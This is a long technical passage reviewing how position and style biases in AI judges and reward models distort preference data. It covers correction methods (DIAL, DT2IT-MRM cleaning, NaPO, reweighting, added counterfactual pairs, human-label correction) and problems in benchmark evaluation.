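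The remedy takes fairly little computation. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three different orders achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders did, and five achieved about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, but repeating one fixed order ten times achieved only 8% of the improvement. Telling the judge to ignore the order hardly reduced the bias, while adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third. A developer who shuffles the criteria should use the same orders for every answer to a prompt, because different orders could themselves create differences between the answers' scores.

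### Estimating the position bonus

Instead of asking about every pair twice, a developer can estimate the position bonus and subtract it. In Cai and colleagues' method, DIAL, the log-odds that judge k prefers item i to item j are

s_ki - s_kj + a b_k

where s_ki and s_kj are the judge's underlying scores for the two items and b_k is its bonus for the first slot. The number a is 1 if i comes first and -1 if j does. The method estimates all the scores and the bonus together from many comparisons.

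The position bonus can be estimated and removed even if the judge sees each pair in only one order. Suppose A always comes before B, and both always come before C. The true gaps in log-odds are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. If the answer shown first gets a bonus of 2, the observed log-odds are 3, 3 and 4. Without the bonus, the first two would add up to the third. Their sum is too high by 2, which is the size of the bonus. Subtracting 2 from each observed value gives the true gaps from three comparisons instead of six.

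If there are only two models and the stronger one always comes first, this check is impossible, so the method can't separate quality from position. Cai and colleagues prove that separating the two requires a suitable loop of comparisons, such as the triangle above or one pair compared in both orders.

The DIAL study collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 judges on three text benchmarks. One test used five order-sensitive judges and swapped the answers in only 5% of the pairs. Methods that ignored order became less accurate, while DIAL stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position.

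A judge without position bias can still disagree with people, so DIAL also adjusts the scores using a limited number of human comparisons. It relies more on the human labels when the judges' scores predict them poorly. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on chatbot answers, DIAL matched a held-out human ranking well with few human labels. A ranking based on human labels alone needed at least 800 comparisons before the calculation worked every time.

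The main limitation for preference data is that DIAL assigns a single bonus to each judge, whereas measured position bias varies with the task and with how close the answers are. The experiments also rank models across many prompts, not individual answers to one prompt. DIAL is therefore a natural way to correct model comparisons, but its value for labelling single pairs is less certain.

### Turning image preferences into comparison questions

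DT2IT-MRM also uses preference data in which people compared two generated images for the same text prompt. A reward model that scores written answers can't use this data directly. An earlier method, Omni-Reward, treats each image as the input and the text prompt as the answer, then trains the reward model to score the prompt higher when it is paired with the chosen image than with the rejected one.

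Zhang and colleagues give the reward model both images, the text prompt and an instruction to compare them. The two candidate answers are sentences such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse, and the one that matches the human preference is the chosen answer. They randomize the order of the images and train the reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The images must be in random order because their order is part of the reward model's input, unlike the order of answers in a judge's prompt. If the better image always came first, "Image 1 is better" would always be the chosen answer, and the reward model could get every training pair right without using the images. Shuffling makes each sentence correct about half the time, so the model cannot predict the chosen answer from the text alone. The two sentences also have the same style and length.

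Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on 50,000 of these image preferences in each format. Overall accuracy on the three benchmarks was 63.1% with the comparison questions and 53.0% with Omni-Reward's format, which is close to guessing. They used the new format for 133,000 pairs in the final dataset. The experiment supports the new format as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much the shuffling contributed, because they didn't train a version with a fixed image order.

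## Repairing preference data that already exists

Developers often start from a dataset that someone else has labelled, so they cannot choose which models write the answers or how they are presented to the judge. They can still change labels, give some pairs more weight, add new pairs, or use a few human labels to correct the rest. The right choice depends on whether the labels contain scattered errors or consistently favour a style, because methods that work well on scattered errors can leave a style bias unchanged or even strengthen it.

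### How DT2IT-MRM cleans public datasets

Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on the 470,000 pairs they had built themselves. They then added five public datasets in two rounds: RLAIF-V, VLFeedback and POVID in the first, and WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF in the second. Each new dataset goes through three steps:

1. Several reward models score both answers in every pair. Their combined verdict gives the preference strength, which is negative when they favour the rejected answer. The pipeline sorts the negative pairs by strength and swaps the labels of the most negative half.

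2. The team's own current reward model scores every pair. If it agrees with the label, the pair stays.

3. Several multimodal judges compare the answers in the remaining pairs, each judge in both orders. The majority of votes sets the label, and a tie removes the pair.

With three judges, for example, each pair gets six votes, and a judge that always picks the first slot gives one to each answer.

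Zhang and colleagues add the cleaned pairs to the existing training data and train a new reward model on the result. They use this model to repeat steps 2 and 3 on all the pairs, including their own original ones, and then train again. Two rounds therefore take four training runs after the initial one.

The second step avoids most of the judge calls that relabelling would need. If the reward model disagreed with 20% of 470,000 public pairs, three judges would need about 560,000 calls to check those pairs in both orders, compared with about 2.8 million to check every pair.

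The loop removes few pairs. Zhang and colleagues' own data and the five uncleaned datasets total 942,000 pairs, and the final set has 929,000. Cleaning therefore mostly means keeping or changing labels. The changes seem to have helped overall, since benchmark accuracy was higher with the cleaned data than with the uncleaned data.

Swapping a fixed half of the negative pairs is the riskiest step, because the fraction doesn't depend on how many labels were wrong to begin with. Suppose the voting reward models are right about 80% of pairs, whether or not the existing label is correct. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs with 300 wrong labels, the models contradict 240 wrong labels and 140 correct ones. If the swapped half has the same mixture, swapping fixes 120 wrong labels and makes 70 correct ones wrong. With only 50 wrong labels in the dataset, the models contradict 40 wrong labels and 190 correct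 ones, so swapping fixes 20 and makes 95 wrong.

The real results should be better than this, since the most negative pairs probably contain more true errors than the rest. The next two steps can also catch a bad swap, provided the current reward model doesn't make the same mistake as the voters. Still, developers should have people check a sample of the negative pairs before swapping any. Zhang and colleagues leave out the swap when they recheck the combined data.

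### When the reward model shares the bias

A reward model that favours a style will tend to agree with labels that favour the same style. In each of 1,000 hypothetical pairs, one answer has bullet points and the other is plain. Each kind of answer is better in half of the pairs, and 20% of the labels are wrong at random. The reward model used for cleaning favours bullet points, and it picks the right answer in 90% of pairs when the bulleted answer is better but in only 60% when the plain one is.

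| | Pairs | Bulleted answer chosen | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 1,000 | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| Pairs the reward model approves | 650 | 61.5% | 7.7% |
| After perfect judges relabel the rest | 1,000 | 53.0% | 5.0% |
| After judges with the same bias relabel the rest | 1,000 | 60.5% | 15.1% |

In every row after the first, the labels are more accurate than before, but bullet points now predict the winner. A developer who measured only accuracy would call the cleaning a success, and the next reward model would learn the new pattern and apply it in the following round.

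Unbiased judges correct most of the labelling errors the bias caused, because the pairs sent to them include many in which the plainly written answer should have been preferred. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't reduce a style bias.

Rechecking data with a reward model trained on the same data is an even weaker test. For example, the reward model that Li, Wen and colleagues trained on POVID matched every label on held-out POVID pairs, so as a filter it would have removed none of them. Zhang and colleagues' first check avoids this problem because their initial reward model hadn't been trained on the public datasets, but their second check doesn't avoid it.

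POVID also shows why cleaning can't repair a dataset in which the right answer is recognisable by its style, even when the labels are correct. Its rejected answers do contain errors, so a perfect judge would leave the labels alone and the traces of editing would remain. A simple safeguard is to count how often the longer or more heavily formatted answer wins before and after each round of cleaning. If that share moves away from 50% and people don't agree with the changes, the filter is probably adding its own bias.

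### Losses designed for random errors

Some developers leave the labels alone and use a loss that reacts less to wrong ones. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) proposed such a loss, NaPO, for DPO in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*. They had a model answer with either the image or the question hidden, and used its replies as rejected answers. Sometimes the reply was good anyway. A model that can't see the picture may still guess correctly that a bear is brown, which makes the label on that pair arbitrary.

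Let p be the probability that the model being trained assigns to the label. The usual loss is -log p, and NaPO replaces it with

(1 - p^q) / q

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 - p. The difference matters most for labels that the model finds implausible. If p is 0.1, the usual loss pulls the answers' scores towards the label with a strength of 1 - p, or 0.9. NaPO multiplies this by p^q, so with q = 0.5 the pull is only 0.28. The method sets q during training, using a higher value when the model sees little difference between the answers.

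With LLaVA 1.5 7B, the full method reduced the share of image descriptions that mentioned an invented object to 25.7%, compared with 29.0% when the ordinary DPO loss replaced its own. The method's loss therefore seems to reduce the errors it was designed to address.

A style bias is different because the wrong labels all point the same way. If a reward model can fit each kind of pair exactly, minimising this loss gives a gap between the two rewards of

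log-odds of the labels / (1 - q)

With q = 0.5, the robust loss makes every gap twice as large as the usual loss does. This helps with position bias when the answers are shown in random order. In the earlier example, position bias shrank a true gap of 1 to 0.45, and doubling it gives 0.9. But doubling makes style bias worse. In a second example, the plain answer was slightly better, but the judge preferred the bulleted one 62% of the time. The usual loss gives the bulleted answer a lead of 0.5, and the robust loss increases that lead to 1.

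The loss follows the majority of labels on similar pairs. That is sensible when errors are random and rare, but if most labels on a certain kind of pair favour the wrong answer, the correct labels look like noise. Zhang, Tang and colleagues leave open whether NaPO can handle errors in AI-generated data more broadly.

### Giving more weight to pairs that the text can't explain

Li, Wen and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach, giving more weight to pairs that contradict the easy pattern. They train two reward models side by side from the same starting weights. The main one sees the image and the text, while the auxiliary one sees only the text and so learns whatever shortcuts the text offers. If L and L_text are their losses on a pair, the main model's loss on that pair is multiplied by

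weight = L_text / (L_text + L)

The weight is high when the text-only model gets the pair wrong and low when it easily gets it right. The table shows three pairs on which the main model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8.

| Text-only model's probability for the correct answer | L_text | L | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.84 |

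The last pair counts about 4.5 times as much as the first. The weights change as both models learn, but each update to the main model treats them as constants. Otherwise the main model could lower its loss by changing the weights instead of ranking the answers better.

Including L in the denominator also limits the harm from wrong labels. If a label is wrong and both models have similarly high losses on it, the weight is about 0.5, whereas a weight based only on the text-only loss would be among the highest. Some risk remains because 0.5 is still more than most easy pairs receive.

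Li, Wen and colleagues relate the weight to how much the image reduces the uncertainty left by the text. If the image removes a fraction ρ of that uncertainty, the weight is approximately 1/(2 - ρ). The weight rises from 0.5 when the image removes none of the uncertainty to 1 when it removes all of it. The formula holds only on average and for well-trained models, so the weights of individual pairs can fall below 0.5.

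Across the six tests on unfamiliar datasets, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. On new pairs from the dataset used for training, it fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. This small loss would be consistent with the reward model no longer using some patterns that worked only on that dataset. Smaller versions of InternVL2 also improved on unfamiliar data, the 2B model by 6.4 points and the 4B model by 6.8.

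The researchers also repeated the best-of-64 test. Each cell below gives the figure for the standard reward model first, then the reweighted one. MMHal-V scores answers for accuracy about the image, and higher scores are better.

| Training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0, 50.2 | 80.5, 84.7 | 3.70, 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7, 47.3 | 69.6, 73.8 | 3.43, 3.71 |
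| RLHF-V | 39.9, 44.5 | 73.1, 79.6 | 3.55, 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine cases. In three of them, selecting with the standard reward model gave lower scores than not selecting at all, while selecting with the reweighted model gave higher scores.

The improvement with POVID is surprising because the text-only model ranks 99.5% of POVID's pairs correctly, which leaves very few counterexamples for reweighting to emphasise. Reweighting may instead help because pairs that fit a pattern lose weight once the text-only model has learned it, so the main model is trained less to use that pattern.

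This method has the best multimodal evidence of any repair in this section, and it can work without anyone first identifying the shortcut. But it also reduces the weight of pairs where the text alone is a legitimate reason to prefer one answer, for example because the other contradicts itself. A developer concerned only with style could replace the auxiliary model with one that uses only length, number of headings and similar counts. Li, Wen and colleagues say that the method allows other auxiliary models, but they tested only the text-only version. Training the second model also takes considerably more compute, although developers can discard it afterwards.

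### Adding pairs in which the favoured style loses

Reweighting needs some pairs that contradict the shortcut. If the dataset has too few, developers can write them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this on text-only reward models for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers did the following:

1. They searched the reward models' original training data for pairs in which neither answer had the feature.

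2. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add it, for instance by making the answer wordier.

3. They paired the original chosen answer with the rewritten one, and kept the original as the winner.

4. They trained four existing reward models further on these pairs. For some features, they mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena so that the data didn't become too unusual.

Between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature were enough to change the models' preferences. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first column of results shows how often the reward models preferred an answer with the feature exaggerated. The second shows how often they disagreed with the majority of three people.

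| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | -29.8 (-43.2 to -16.5) | -22.7 (-36.0 to -9.4) |
| Jargon | -25.8 (-39.1 to -12.5) | -17.0 (-31.1 to -2.9) |
| Length | -15.2 (-29.7 to -0.7) | -3.4 (-17.8 to +11.0) |
| List formatting | -10.0 (-20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (-5.4 to +14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | -7.9 (-22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (-11.0 to +18.7) |

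The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their RewardBench scores hardly changed. The benefit is clear only for vagueness and jargon. For lists and agreement, the models were already no more biased than people, so the new pairs probably overcorrected them.

The design makes that predictable, because the answer with the feature is always the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer is better by 1 and the reward model adds a bonus of γ to the rejected answer for the feature, so the gap in rewards is 1 - γ. The loss is 0.31 when γ is 0 and 0.13 when γ is -1, so training pushes the reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. Only the other data and the short training limit the penalty.

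Developers can train a model not to favour formatting by pairing an answer with a reformatted version of the same content and labelling the pair a tie. With the loss for graded labels given earlier and a label of ½, the loss is 0.69 when γ is 0 and 0.81 when γ is 1 or -1, so training pushes the bonus towards zero. The balanced pairs suggested earlier, in which the formatted answer wins exactly half the time, have a similar effect and also train the model to score quality. If people prefer the formatted version somewhat more than half the time, the tie's label can be that rate instead of ½.

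The researchers also combined 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The reward models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, while the human rate was 33.7%. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. So one set of new pairs can reduce several biases at once, at least when the developer knows which ones to target.

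These results don't include a test of the recipe on multimodal reward models. With images, a rewrite that lengthens an answer can easily add a claim about the picture, and the model then learns about accuracy instead of length from the pair. GPT-4o also writes only the rejected answer, so the model could learn to identify that answer by GPT-4o's wording unless GPT-4o rewrites both answers, as it did for the researchers' test pairs.

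### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Adding pairs requires a list of biases. A small set of human labels can correct a judge's preferences without one, because it shows directly where the judge and people differ. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, developed such a method for DPO. The judge labels a large set of N pairs. It also labels a small set of n pairs that already have human labels, and the loss becomes

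L = average over N pairs of ℓ(AI label) - average over n pairs of w × [ℓ(AI label) - ℓ(human label)]

Here ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss on one pair. The second average estimates how much the judge's errors distort the first, so subtracting it removes the distortion on average. The weight w is 1 if both sets of answers come from the same source.

On pairs where the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it has a simple form. If m is the reward of the answer that the person preferred minus the reward of the other, then

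ℓ(AI label) - ℓ(human label) = -log σ(-m) + log σ(m) = m

Each disagreement therefore lowers the total loss when m rises, so it pulls the model towards the human choice.

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs of equally good answers, where one answer in each pair has bullet points, and it chooses the bulleted answer 70% of the time. People labelling 1,000 similar pairs choose the bulleted answer 50% of the time.

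| Training method | Share of labels favouring bullet points | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 70% | 0.85 |
| AI and human labels mixed together | 68% | 0.76 |
| AI labels with the human correction | 50% | 0 |

Mixing in the human labels hardly helps because the AI labels outnumber them. The correction estimates the 20-point difference from the human labels and applies that estimate to the whole dataset.

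But the correction adds random error, so training on the human labels alone can work better. In this example, the combined method gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only if the judge agrees with people on more than about 73% of pairs. Xia and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a model trained only on the small trusted set, so they don't show how often the human labels alone would work better in practice.

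The method depends on several assumptions:

- **The human labels are right.** They must reflect the preferences that the developer wants, and follow the Bradley-Terry model. Any bias that people share with the judge will remain.

- **The small set covers the large one.** If the two sets contain different kinds of answers, w corrects for this. An answer that is twice as common in the large set as in the small one contributes a factor of 2. But if a style never appears in the small set, no weight can show how people would judge it.

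- **The rewards stay within limits.** The pull from a disagreement never fades, so a very flexible model could lower the loss without end by memorising those pairs. The theory rules this out by assuming that rewards are bounded.

Under slightly stronger conditions, the error from the human sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. Halving this error requires either four times as many human labels or a judge that disagrees with people a quarter as often. The simplest way to satisfy the second assumption is to have people label a random sample of the dataset itself, because w is then 1 and does not have to be estimated.

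Xia and colleagues tested the method on three text tasks, each with a different bias built into the judge. The trusted labels covered 20% of the data. The table gives the trained models' win rates against a standard opponent, with a margin of error of about 1 to 2 points.

| Task | Judge's bias | Mixed labels | With correction | Trusted labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | First position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
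| Summaries | Longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Its own likely wording | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction recovered 29% to 55% of what the developers lost by using a biased judge. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5% even when trusted labels covered only 5% of the 14,764 prompts. The gain on dialogue is less certain, and each figure comes from a single training run.

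These "trusted" labels came from other AI models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue, which also graded the results. When GPT-6 Luna graded them instead, the gains fell to 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue. The experiments therefore show that the method can move a model towards a chosen set of preferences, but they don't yet show how well it works with human labels.

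In principle, the same correction applies to a multimodal reward model, because its loss has the same form as the DPO loss. Getting enough labels may be harder. A few hundred can be enough to estimate a judge's overall preference for bullet points, but its bias may differ between charts, photographs and geometry, and each would then need its own sample.

### Correcting the reward model after training

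If retraining is too expensive, developers can adjust the finished reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues' 2025 calibration method fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues look for a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracks the unwanted feature, and remove its contribution. The evidence for both methods comes from text.

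Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested both methods on five reward models by using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers. The length calibration worked well by the usual measure. Across all answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and there the calibration often overcorrected. The four strongest reward models came to favour shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On a set of school mathematics problems, one reward model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate. The internal-activation method still helped four of the five reward models, but it too lowered the quality of the chosen answers in at least one setting.

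### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues also found that a correction can work as intended on its target and still make the model worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, where the reward was a reward model's score minus a length penalty. They did four training runs with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
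|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

In the third row, a value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence was useless as a guide, and 1 would mean that it was perfect. The model became shorter, more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

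Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A likely cause is that expressions of doubt make answers longer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to favour the confident answers that remain. In the bench example, a length penalty could remove the remark that the photograph doesn't show the park's name, although nobody has repeated this experiment with images.

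They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect the problem, even with perfect quality scores. The same corrected reward can improve one starting model and harm another, because training leads each to different new answers. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases, and none reported enough about the trained model's answers to rule out substitution.

The experiment used a length penalty rather than a repaired dataset, but balancing a dataset on one feature can have a similar effect. Suppose a judge that favours length and penalises doubt labels 1,000 pairs, each with exactly one answer that expresses doubt. The doubtful answer is usually the longer one, so the two biases partly offset each other in the labels.

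| | Pairs | Longer answer chosen | Doubtful answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer expresses doubt | 800 | 440 | 440 |
| The shorter answer expresses doubt | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 480 |

Correcting one bias in a preference dataset can worsen another. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time and doubtful answers win 48%, so a developer balances only length, randomly discarding 200 of the 600 pairs in which the longer answer won. Length then no longer predicts the label, but doubtful answers win only 42% of the remaining pairs. Balancing both features together, or rechecking the other features after each change, would catch this shift before it reached a reward model.

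## Checking whether the debiasing worked

A method can make a judge or reward model more accurate without making it less biased. Jwa and colleagues tested several ways of prompting GPT-4.1 as a judge on VL-RewardBench. TextGrad, which rewrites the prompt using labelled examples, raised accuracy from 62.9% to 73.0%, but the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped fell from 80.1% to 74.9%. Their own method, which re-evaluates only the pairs whose verdict changed after the swap, raised this share to 94.0% but accuracy only to 67.6%.

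Anyone who debiases a dataset needs to check both whether the resulting reward model is better and whether it is less biased. Zhang and colleagues' DT2IT-MRM paper provides a lot of evidence on the first question but very little on the second.

### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues use three benchmarks made of answer pairs with known preferences.

- **VL-RewardBench** has 1,247 pairs, of which 749 test for false details, 317 test reasoning and 181 are general questions.
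- **Multimodal RewardBench** has 4,711 public pairs covering correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images.
- **MM-RLHF-RewardBench** has only 170 pairs and comes from the team that built the MM-RLHF dataset.

The main competing model is *BaseReward* (2025), a reward model trained on 2.8 million pairs. Skywork-VL Reward is a publicly released reward model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

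| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | 70.2 | 75.3 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | 74.4 | 65.9 | 73.9 |
| BaseReward | 82.2 | 72.8 | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 |

The overall figure counts every pair equally, so Multimodal RewardBench, which has 77% of the pairs, accounts for nearly all of DT2IT-MRM's 5.3-point lead over BaseReward. If each benchmark counted equally, the lead would be 1.9 points. The difference on VL-RewardBench is within sampling error, and BaseReward's lead on the smallest benchmark amounts to four pairs.

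Part of the lead comes from a newer starting model. DT2IT-MRM builds on Qwen3-VL-8B and BaseReward on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its three scores give an overall score of about 79%. So nearly three-quarters of the lead remains when both reward models start from the same model.

BaseReward's published scores on VL-RewardBench are inconsistent. Its scores on the benchmark's three parts, weighted by size, average 86.1%, but the reported score is 82.2%. Zhang and colleagues point this out and say they couldn't reproduce the results because the model isn't public. If 86.1% is correct, BaseReward is ahead on that benchmark, but its overall score rises only to about 76%.

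Scores on the safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench call for more caution. Li, Fan and colleagues trained scoring layers on altered captions and found that the smallest scored 99.8% on these pairs while a larger one scored 18.7%. The two had opposite length preferences, and they concluded that this category mostly measured length for their models. With the same starting model, DT2IT-MRM scores 96.9% on safety and BaseReward 81.5%, one of the largest gaps between them. But length on the safety pairs can't explain DT2IT-MRM's whole lead. It still averages 70.9% against BaseReward's 66.9% on the five categories Li, Fan and colleagues use to compare models, which exclude safety and short image questions.

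Their own best model, from October 2026, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench and 73.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. Both scores are well below DT2IT-MRM's, though they trained only a few thousand parameters and used no human preference labels.

### What each step added

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model at each stage of the pipeline.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
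|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise scoring only | 355,000 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| With the diversity step | 405,000 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
| With pointwise scoring | 337,000 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| With image comparison questions | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 79.4 |
| With uncleaned public data | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 75.5 |
| With cleaned public data instead | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 |

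The pointwise step raised accuracy by 1.8 points while removing 68,000 pairs, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong. The diversity step raised it by 0.8 points, or about 50 of the 6,128 test pairs, so a second training run might give a different result. However, both steps improved scores on all three benchmarks.

Cleaning gives a gain of 5.0 points over the uncleaned mixture, but only 1.1 points over leaving out the public data altogether. In the second comparison, accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench doesn't change. Most of the benefit therefore comes from undoing the damage that the raw data caused.

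The uncleaned mixture did better than the cleaned one by six pairs on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The mixture includes the MM-RLHF training data, which closely resembles this benchmark. Cleaning may have overturned some correct human labels, or it may have removed patterns that help only on this test.

### Comparisons at equal size

Zhang and colleagues also compared samples of their single-image pairs with equal numbers of pairs from four public datasets. One of these, MMPR, relies largely on rules that check the final answer.

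| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 51.2 | 75.7 | **94.7** | 71.2 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 50,000 | **75.9** | **78.0** | 77.1 | **77.5** |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | **77.9** | 71.9 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83,000 | 76.3 | **79.1** | **76.5** | **78.5** |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 63.4 | 74.9 | **81.8** | 72.7 |
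| DT2IT-MRM | 317,000 | **77.9** | **79.1** | 80.6 | **78.9** |
| MMPR | 337,000 | 70.9 | 64.4 | 73.5 | 65.9 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 337,000 | **77.7** | **78.8** | **81.2** | **78.7** |

The new data do better overall every time but lose three of the twelve individual comparisons. The loss to VLFeedback is only two pairs. The loss to MM-RLHF is large, at 17.6 points, but is on MM-RLHF's own benchmark. The same MM-RLHF model scores close to chance on VL-RewardBench, which we would expect if it had learned the styles of a fixed set of models, although the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of question.

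RLAIF-V may have done better because it overlaps with the test. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs overlap with RLAIF-V's training data. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, while models not trained on it scored 60% to 64%. The advantage disappeared on the other pairs. Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping samples from their own data but don't say whether they did the same for the datasets they compared it with.

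DT2IT-MRM does better than BaseReward with a third as many pairs, but the table suggests that this has more to do with what the pairs contain than with data efficiency. Going from 50,000 to 337,000 of the new pairs adds only 1.2 points, so the number of pairs matters little in this range. About 2 million of BaseReward's 2.8 million pairs also come from MMPR, the weakest of the four public datasets in this comparison.

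### What the experiments leave open

Zhang and colleagues try to remove style bias by taking the initial answers to each prompt from a single model, but they don't test this step separately. Every version of the pipeline in the ablation includes it. The comparison with MM-RLHF changes the prompts, judge and filters as well as the number of models, and RLAIF-V also samples from one model.

The paper doesn't measure either bias before and after the pipeline. It reports no swap test for GPT-5.2, no count of how often the longer or more formatted answer wins, and no test of the finished reward model on pairs that differ only in style. Higher benchmark accuracy can't replace these measurements, because the benchmarks may reward some of the same styles.

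The gain from pointwise scoring is also ambiguous. Removing labels where the two passes disagree filters out errors caused by position bias, but it also filters out ordinary mistakes. If GPT-5.2 misread a chart in one pass and read it correctly in the other, the passes would disagree regardless of the order of the answers.

The scores that the pipeline already produces could partly show whether the debiasing worked, without another call to the judge. For each initial answer, a team could subtract the pointwise score from the listwise score, then average the differences by place in the list. Answers sampled from one model with the same prompt are interchangeable, so without position bias the averages should be about equal. If the average for first place were 0.4 points higher than the average for last place, that gap would be the size of the position bias between them. The paper gives no link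 to the data or code that other teams would need to run this check.

Two reward models can also score nearly the same on one benchmark but have different strengths that only show up on another. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two scoring layers on separate parts of the same set of altered captions. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the layers scored 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the first was less accurate than the second on pairs about false details (72.0% against 78.4%) but more accurate on reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

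### The R1-Reward evaluation

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported the best results at the time on all three benchmarks. *DT2IT-MRM* found that this evaluation always put the chosen answer first, and that the model often fell into repetitive loops, so the code couldn't extract a verdict. Its rerun gave very different scores.

| Benchmark | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 71.9% | 50.8% |
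| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2% | 53.0% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 80.6% | 47.7% |

The drop of 21 to 33 points reflects more than position bias. In the rerun, R1-Reward got only 27.5% of the coding pairs right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so missing verdicts probably account for many of the errors. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many replies lacked a readable verdict or how accurate the rest were.

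R1-Reward's training data put the better answer first in half of the pairs, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore order. The BaseReward paper also describes R1-Reward as highly sensitive to the order of the answers, although it repeats R1-Reward's published scores. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, R1-Reward provided the reward by comparing eight answers in all 56 ordered pairs, so each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Used this way, R1-Reward improved the trained model on most tests, so its verdicts do contain some useful information.

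Kirin (2026) measures the same mistake more cleanly in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. In an earlier version of the paper, he trained a small evaluator on pairs of text answers in random order but tested it with the preferred answer always first. The evaluator scored 94.9% on that test, 19.2% with the preferred answer second, and 64.7% when he combined both orders.

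Let s(c, r) be the evaluator's score with the chosen answer first and s(r, c) its score with the rejected answer first, where a positive score favours whichever answer comes first. Kirin splits these into two parts:

content = ½[s(c, r) - s(r, c)]

order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

The content part determines the 64.7% figure. The order part averaged +1.26, enough to make the evaluator pick the first answer both times in 75.8% of pairs.

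The error also misled him about training. Over five rounds, accuracy with the fixed order rose from 83.0% to 94.9% and then fell to 63.0%, while accuracy with both orders rose slightly, from 63.7% to 65.3%. The apparent peak came when the evaluator favoured the first answer most strongly, so choosing a version by its fixed-order score would have meant picking the most biased one.

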